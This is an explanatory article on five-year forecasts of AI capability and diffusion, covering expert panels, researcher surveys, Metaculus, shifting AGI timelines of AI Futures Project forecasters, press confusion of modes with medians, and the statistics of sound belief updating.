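# Five-year forecasts of how AI capabilities spread, and why their timing is uncertain

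## What a five-year forecast of AI's spread claims

Researchers, companies and governments regularly publish forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do in the economy and in daily life about five years ahead. Some forecasts concern the technology itself, such as an AI system's score on a hard mathematics test. Others concern its use at work, the electricity it will use, or its effects on jobs and growth. Diffusion is economists' term for the process by which a working invention spreads and changes the economy, which can take decades even for the most powerful technologies.

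A single number about the future of AI usually depends on several predictions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI professionals, skilled forecasters and the US public, describes economic forecasts about AI as unavoidably joint forecasts of how capable the systems become and how far they spread. A person who expects little extra growth may doubt that the systems will become capable enough or that firms will use them, and readers cannot tell which from the growth figure alone.

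### From capability to effect

Diffusion has four stages, and AI coding tools pass through all of them. A capability is something an AI system has shown it can do, whether or not anyone uses it. For a coding tool, that might mean completing, in a test, programming jobs that would take an experienced person a full day. Karger and colleagues included such capabilities in their scenarios for 2030 and told respondents to set adoption aside. Respondents were also told to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system could match people on cost and reliability, so an expensive demonstration that works one time in five would not count.

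A capability becomes available when many actors can get it. This can happen when a company releases the coding tool as a product or cuts its price, or when a developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A coding capability is not available while only the system's maker can use it.

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use the capability, or the share of work hours that involve it. These measures can differ widely. Most programmers at a firm might open a coding assistant at least once a month but use it in only a tenth of their working hours, so a forecast of adoption is ambiguous unless the forecaster names the measure.

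An effect is a change in some outcome that adoption causes, such as more finished software or fewer vacancies for junior programmers. It is hard to show that adoption caused a change. Karger and colleagues report that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Danish data, but no strong link between those declines and which firms had adopted generative AI. Junior hiring can therefore fall when a forecast said it would, without AI being the cause.

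### The panel and its questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a good source of such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans monthly surveys for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the first three rounds. At least one of these rounds was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions.

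Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and written rules for settling the answers later. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win accuracy prizes under proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they believe.

The experts who answered differed somewhat from those invited. About 28% of them had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that their headline results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

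LEAP's questions come in the three forms that almost all AI forecasts take, one of which is a date for a milestone. A forecaster's uncertainty about the arrival date, the day the milestone is met, is a probability distribution. The median date is the point by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. In the spring of 2026 the panel answered such a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), demandingly defined as AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. Someone who holds both views gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so that person's median date without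 the condition is later than 2050.

A forecast can also give the probability that something will happen by a certain date. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems) by 2030, and a 60% chance that it will do so by 2040. The period a forecast covers is its forecast window, and the chance that the event happens before the window ends is the window probability. A fixed window ends on a set date. When LEAP's experts first answered questions about the end of 2030, that date was five and a half years away; by October 2026 it was little more than four years away. A rolling window always ends five years from now. Dates and window probabilities describe the same distribution, so a forecaster who says 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 has a median date in the 2030s.

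The remaining kind of forecast gives the value of a quantity at a future date. In LEAP's best-known example, experts forecast the share of US work hours that will be assisted by generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in 2030. The median forecast was 18%.

Any of these forms can include a condition, which is the most direct way to separate capability from effect. Karger and colleagues asked for economic forecasts that assumed "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Under that assumption, experts expected the share of Americans in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed roughly half of the fall to AI, and only that half is an effect in the sense used here.

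### What a median and a quartile mean

For most quantities, Murphy and colleagues asked each expert for three numbers. The expert thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below the 25th percentile (the lower quartile), an even chance of falling below the 50th percentile (the median), and a one-in-four chance of falling above the 75th percentile (the upper quartile). Cut-points like these are called quantiles. The researchers also take a median across experts by putting their answers in order, and they call the middle answer that of the "median expert".

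The 18% forecast for work hours has at least three ranges around it, which are easy to mix up. The middle half of the experts gave medians between 9% and 30%, which shows how much the experts disagreed. The typical expert's own quartiles were 9% and 28%, which shows how unsure one expert was. Murphy and colleagues also averaged all the experts' distributions into one, whose quartiles are 7.3% and 34.6%.

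The table gives several of LEAP's medians for 2030, as Murphy and colleagues reported them in 2025.

| Quantity | Kind | Baseline | Median for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Capability | 19% at the time of the survey | 75% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | Adoption | about 4.1%, November 2024 | 18% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship at least daily | Adoption | 6% | 15% |
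| US electricity used to train and run AI | Input | 1% | 7% |
| Global private investment in AI | Input | $130 billion, 2024 | $260 billion |

Electricity and investment are inputs to building and running AI systems, so they don't measure what anyone gains from those systems. The 7% forecast for electricity is still large, about one and a half times what all US data centres were using when the experts answered. The panel also forecast that white-collar jobs would grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if a recent trend continued. Murphy and colleagues did not ask how much of that gap AI would cause, so it is not necessarily a forecast of jobs lost to AI.

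The baseline the experts saw for work hours, 2%, was flawed. It came from an early draft of the study that measures these hours, and a later draft put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market question that borrows LEAP's wording, lists the panel's medians as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The 2030 forecast is nine times the baseline the experts saw and a little over four times the revised midpoint. The 2025 forecast implied that the share would double within about a year, yet on the revised estimate it was already about 4% in November 2024. Nobody can tell how the experts would have answered with the better number, but those who reasoned in multiples of the baseline would have forecast higher shares.

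### Doubt within forecasters and disagreement between them

The pooled distribution allows a further calculation. Its spread has two sources: each expert is unsure, and the experts differ from one another. The law of total variance separates them exactly:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one forecaster expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) of 10 percentage points. Each forecast has a variance of 100, so the first term is 100. Their means are each 10 points from the average of 20%, so the second term is also 100. The pooled variance is 200, half from each forecaster's own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

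Real panelists resemble that invented pair. Across all the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. For work hours in 2030, the split is 53% to 47%, with a pooled standard deviation of 22 points. If the experts all came to share one central estimate but each stayed as uncertain as before, that standard deviation would fall only to about 16 points. Picking the best expert in advance would not make the forecast precise either. The exact shares depend on how the researchers fitted a full curve to the few quantiles each person gave, and the tails of that curve are partly guesswork.

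### How one question changed its meaning

LEAP's most quoted early result was about general progress. The experts read three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

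The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. Critics pointed out that this is a forecast of vote share. An expert who is certain that 23% of a divided panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but an expert who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it may give the same answer.

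Even a careful respondent's answer can differ noticeably from what they believe. For example, a respondent might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it does not. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26%. This is the best answer if the scoring penalises squared errors, as LEAP's did, but the best answer would be 10% if it penalised absolute errors.

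The researchers asked about a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a definite result for scoring and rewarding forecasts. They accepted the criticism of their reporting, and the corrected text describes the figures as forecasts of the percentage of panelists who will choose each scenario. The correction could not fix the data, though. At least one respondent has said he misread the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% mixes vote shares and probabilities in unknown proportions.

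Karger and colleagues, some of whom also work on LEAP, later gave a different sample very similar scenarios and asked directly for the probability of each. Economists on average gave moderate or rapid progress 61.4%, which leaves nearly 39% for slow progress, well above LEAP's 28%. They gave the rapid scenario 14%, and AI experts gave it 16%. The surveys also differ in their participants and dates, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is in the direction expected from the arithmetic, since anyone who expects a divided panel will make the three shares more equal.

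The choice of scenarios was also open to dispute. Respondents had to pick the best match of three, so "slow" also covered any outcome with less progress than its description. One critic thought even the slow scenario, which included household robots that could load a dishwasher, was wildly optimistic for 2030. Some panelists thought AI had already reached that level when they answered.

### Early, late and never

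A milestone is early if it arrives before the forecaster's median date and late if it arrives after. Both terms require the forecaster to have stated a probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a median date of 2031, with quartiles of 2028 and 2037, and it arrives in 2035. It is four years late against the median but well within the middle half of the forecaster's distribution. If the quartiles had been 2030 and 2032, the same arrival would count heavily against the forecast.

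The same applies to forecasts of quantities. If generative AI assists 10% of US work hours in 2030, adoption will have been slower than LEAP's median forecast of 18%, but still above the typical expert's lower quartile of 9%. When forecasts are well calibrated, half of all outcomes should be slower than the median, and a quarter should be slower than the slow-side quartile. One late outcome is therefore only weak evidence of a bad forecaster, and it takes a long run of them on separate questions to make the evidence strong.

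"Never" means that a milestone does not arrive at any date, for instance because a cheaper method makes it pointless or a law blocks it. Forecasts seldom give this outcome its own probability. If an expert sees a 60% chance of an AI-assisted Millennium Prize solution by 2040, the remaining 40% covers both a later solution, such as one in 2045, and no solution ever. If a milestone has not arrived when the forecast period ends, a late arrival and no arrival will look the same at that point.

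## How far forecasts of AI progress have moved

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have publicly given dates for AGI for years, so their changes of mind are unusually easy to follow. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland is one of the leaders of Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group whose April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI dates that the two men could find in their records up to January 2026. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

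The last row of the table is calculated. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), both men said that their median forecasts for AGI had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | about 2050 |
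| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast came forward by more than 40 years between 2018 and the end of 2022, then stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 for the next three years. Lifland's came forward by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, then moved later by about four years.

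The oldest entries in the table are less reliable than they look. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-machine parity a 30% chance by 2040, and early in 2020 he raised that to 40%. He stated no median either time. The dates of 2070 and 2050 are later guesses at what those probabilities implied, so a rise of ten percentage points appears in the table as a shift of 20 years. Anyone who expects a milestone decades from now spreads the probability thinly over many years, so a small change in probability moves the median a long way. The 2030 entry was Kokotajlo's date for a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. That point may not coincide with AGI, so part of the 20-year drop during 2020 may come from forecasting a different event.

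A forecaster can also move to a later date while expecting about the same wait as in an earlier forecast. In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, about four and a half years away. It was still 2027 in January 2025, when that was two and a half years away. A year later he had moved it to December 2030, nearly five years away, which was roughly the wait he had expected in 2022.

### The moves of 2026

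In 2026 the group shifted its focus to milestones that come before AGI. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the April update, Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved both medians slightly earlier again, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland.

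A much larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody slows development substantially on purpose. A company that had to choose between such AI researchers and the world's best human researchers working without AI would choose the AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland brought his forecast forward by about three years in less than three months. His median had been about 2030, according to a post of his that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

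The 2027 date does not belong in the table above, because a superhuman researcher could still be worse than people at other work. For TED-AI, the milestone in the table, the authors gave chances of 35% to 65% of arrival before 2028, so an author's median could be before 2028 or later, depending on where in that range their estimate fell. Ten months earlier, Kokotajlo had put his median at the end of 2030 and Lifland had put his at the start of 2035.

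### Researchers, a forecasting site and a panel

Two people who work together may share the same mistakes, so it helps to set larger groups beside them.

| Who forecasts | What they forecast | Successive values, with the year of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | 50% date for "high-level machine intelligence" | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |
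| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | 50% date for "full automation of labor" | 2136 (2016), 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) |
| Metaculus users | Median date for AGI | about 2070 (2020), 2031 (2025), 2033 (2026) |
| LEAP experts | AI's impact by 2040, on a scale that ends at 10 | 7.86 (2025), 8.06 (2026) |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 7.50 (2025), 7.89 (2026) |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the 2022 and 2023 rounds of a survey with the 2016 round. The research organisation AI Impacts runs the survey, and the respondents are people who publish at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each respondent's probabilities, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and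 October 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT.

Other answers in the same surveys changed much less. The date by which researchers saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2029 to 2027. Forecast dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer forecasts. The headline shift of 13 years is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers' expectations for the next few years had changed.

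AI Impacts collected the answers for the newest round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The date of 2042 therefore does not reflect how researchers reacted to the events of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

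Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of its users, nearly 2,000 of whom have answered its question about AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that their median forecast was 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2033 by February 2026. Over the last year of that period, however, the median moved later, from 2031 to 2033, and the date by which they gave AGI a 25% chance moved from 2027 to 2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their forecasts later during that year. The Metaculus definition includes general robotic ability, so slow progress on robots could delay the date even if AI had already mastered office work. It also leaves out long independent projects and original scientific insight, so a system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

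LEAP's repeated question is about how large AI's effects will be by a fixed year, 2040. It uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their impact on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Respondents gave a probability for each level that AI might reach. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expected level had risen by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

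These changes are small, but unlike the other series, LEAP surveyed the same 264 experts and superforecasters both times, so the changes must come from people changing their minds. When a survey draws a new sample, or a website's users come and go, the average forecast can move even if nobody has changed their view. Grace and colleagues checked one such risk after widening their survey from two venues to six in 2023, and found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. Larger changes in both directions partly cancel out in LEAP's averages. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level.

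### How wording alone shifts a date

The AI Impacts table lists dates decades apart for two nearly identical events. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. In 2023, however, the forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. In 2024, the two dates were still 56 years apart.

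Grace and colleagues gave respondents the same instruction in both questions: "Think feasibility, not adoption." Both dates are therefore forecasts of capability, unless many respondents ignored the instruction. This weakens a possible explanation from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a scholarly review, which describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

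Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Respondents may have given later dates for full automation because they had just thought about the hardest occupation to automate. They first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The question about tasks may also have drawn earlier dates because only that question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. 80,000 Hours suggests that some people pictured humans keeping a few jobs, such as priest, although the instructions were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human.

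Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later. A writer could therefore report that researchers' forecasts had hardly changed or that they showed a long delay, depending on which question the writer chose.

Forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They asked the others for the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the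 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it can't account for that shift because both surveys used both forms. Even the second group's 34 years was shorter than the wait implied by the combined 2022 forecast.

### The reasons forecasters give

New results are the most common reason forecasts change. In July 2022 Lifland moved his forecast to about 2050 after he had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. He later cited GPT-4, and then higher scores than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering.

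Good results can also push a date back if the forecaster had expected better ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans (its METR task length). In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to tasks of eight hours at a 50% success rate by August. Progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years but without any very large jump, and Greenblatt moved to later dates. After a conversation with him that month, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2029 as his own median.

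In early 2026 forecasts moved the other way, toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's April update cites METR's improved set of tasks, strong results from three new models and faster recent growth in the length of METR tasks that models can complete. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change is a judgement, and someone else could see the same model and disagree. The group also compares events with its own AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later at about 75%.

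In November the main new evidence was METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

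Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but thinks much of it should have come months before. In the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If he is right, part of November's movement was a late reaction to old evidence.

Some forecasts have moved because forecasters corrected or replaced their own models. In April 2025, two versions of the *AI 2027* model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own estimate was 2030 because he distrusted the model. He moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 in November because of early results from its replacement. These model changes account for much of his shift to later dates in 2025.

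By August 2026 the group had two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates close to those based on METR task length. AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging but admitted that the authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Three methods are less independent than they appear when the same person chooses their inputs. The METR result in November gave the authors reason to doubt the model again, and they reached no firm conclusion about where it had gone wrong.

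Definitions change too, sometimes without announcement. Kokotajlo's record includes both forecasts of the "point of no return" and a 2023 estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the conditions attached to all its forecasts, which now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the group's supporting documents had implied that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the authors were assuming the opposite. The new condition can only make a date earlier or leave it unchanged. Readers who expect governments or companies to slow AI down would need to add time to any date the group has given since August. A difference from an older date also doesn't always mean that the group has changed its mind about the technology.

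These reasons depend on the forecasters' memory and honesty, and some changes have no clear reason. Lifland writes that he forgets why he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, though he thinks spending time around people with earlier dates played a part. In the comments on a LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster corrected an earlier statement of his views after simply thinking about them more carefully, and added that they "aren't that stable on reflection". In such cases, a change of a year or two may just be noise.

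### How the press mistook a most likely year for a median

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the people behind *AI 2027* had moved their predictions later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, is typical. It describes 2027 as the earlier "most likely" estimate for fully autonomous coding, puts the new estimate in the early 2030s, and gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. A reader would conclude that the authors had added four to seven years to their forecasts.

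The old and new dates were different statistics. The mode is the single most likely year, and it differs from the median whenever a distribution has a long tail of late dates, as nearly all AGI forecasts do. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone these chances:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
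| 2028 | 13% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | – |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is in 2030. If a newspaper reported the mode one year and the median the next, the forecast would seem to have moved three years later, even though it hadn't changed.

Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a co-author says the scenario was faster than the team's medians but close to most of their modes, which were mostly around 2027 or 2028.

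A commenter in that discussion raised a subtler problem. The team seems to have built the scenario by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, which tends to give a date that is too early even for the mode, the single most likely date. For example, suppose that progress needs two stages, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. Adding the most likely length of each stage gives a total of two years, which has only a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4). The most likely total is four years, at 33%, because the stages can take one and three years, three and one, or two each.

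The new dates in the press came from a single run of the model with every input set to its median value, so they were not quite medians either. The result of such a run can differ noticeably from the median of many runs with varied inputs. Several reports also attributed that run to Kokotajlo. According to the group's website, the model used Lifland's inputs by default, and Lifland's dates were about four years later.

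The change is smaller when each man's median is compared with his own earlier one. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, which are still large delays for nine months.

### Disagreement at one time

How much forecasters disagree with each other is separate from how much their forecasts change over time. In 2021 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were 31 years apart. The gap narrowed to 11 years by January 2024 and to three by April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland changed his forecast. Over the next nine months both men moved their medians later, and the gap ended at about four years.

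Even close colleagues who use the same model can be far apart. These were the August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts nearly agree on how soon it could happen, and their medians are within about two years of each other, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Lifland's 90% date is late partly because he allows for unnoticed mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

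The differences between groups are larger still. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about mid-2029, while LEAP's conditional median was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Different definitions explain little of that gap. LEAP's definition limits cost, but it requires AI to match a professional in the top tenth, which is easier than matching top experts, as Kokotajlo's requires. The same LEAP survey asked when an AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, so the groups differ by years even on a measurement only a few steps beyond current results.

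Some AI researchers think the milestone has already been reached. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 4% thought it impossible. The poll defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is easier to meet than Kokotajlo's definition. The sample is too small to give precise shares, but it shows how much researchers can disagree when they answer the same question within about a week of each other.

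Recent forecasting accuracy has not settled these disputes. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

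In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier because of METR's work at Anthropic, while Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts were far too fast, based on OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. He found that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate had grown much more slowly between June and October than in the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, which METR had studied, so the two sides were partly looking at different companies as well as different measures.

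## How much a sound forecast should move

Forecasters who learn something new should usually change their forecasts, so a change is not in itself a fault. Keeping the same AGI date from 2020 to 2026 would be harder to justify than moving it by decades.

Sound forecasts do obey a rule about direction, however. If a forecaster expects to hold a higher probability next month, on average, they should raise it now. Today's probability must therefore equal the expected value of tomorrow's:

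p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)]

E stands for the average over everything the forecaster might learn by tomorrow, weighted by probability. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, and a company is about to publish test results that are equally likely to be good or bad. The forecaster could plan to move to 55% after good results and 25% after bad ones, since these average 40%. If the forecaster planned to move to 55% or 35% instead, the average would be 45%, so today's forecast should be 45%.

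The rule allows rises to be more common than falls, or less common. A forecaster at 80% might have a 90% chance of being at 82% next month and a 10% chance of being at 62%. These average 80%, although the forecast is nine times as likely to rise as to fall. In a discussion of the post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a commenter objects on similar grounds to treating beliefs as a random walk of small, equal steps, which is only one kind of martingale.

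### How much movement to expect in total

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use the martingale property to derive how much a sound forecast should move on average. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

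The proof takes one line of algebra. If p is today's probability and q is tomorrow's, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is one day's movement minus that day's fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because p is already known and q averages p. Adding up the days gives the result for any longer period.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and a forecast that both will land heads:

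| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four sums average 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75, the uncertainty at the start.

If a question starts at 50% and later resolves, the squared moves in a sound forecast have an expected total of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A ten-point move contributes 0.1² = 0.01, so 25 such moves reach that total, as does a single jump from 50% to certainty. A forecaster can therefore change their mind by ten points every few months for years before the answer arrives and still have moved no more than expected.

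A single sound forecast can move much more than the average. Augenblick and Rabin looked for the total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, that a sound forecast starting at 50% would exceed less than 5% of the time, however news arrives. They derive a limit of 5 from their simplest argument and 2.07 from a more complicated one, and their numerical work suggests that the true figure is about 1.31. Even 1.31 equals 131 moves of ten points. They also show that nobody can reject a single forecast for moving too little, because some sound forecasts move toward certainty in tiny steps.

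### When nothing arrives

Time passing without an arrival is also evidence. Suppose a milestone that hasn't arrived always has a 12.9% chance of arriving in the next year. The chance that it doesn't arrive within five years is 0.871⁵, or about 50%, so the median wait is five years. If two years pass without it, the median remaining wait is still five years, because the yearly chance hasn't changed. But the chance that it arrives by the original five-year date has fallen from about 50% to 1 − 0.871³, or about 34%, because only three years remain.

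| End of year, with no arrival so far | Median date | Chance within the next five years | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | end of 2031 | 50% | 50% |
| 2027 | end of 2032 | 50% | 43% |
| 2028 | end of 2033 | 50% | 34% |
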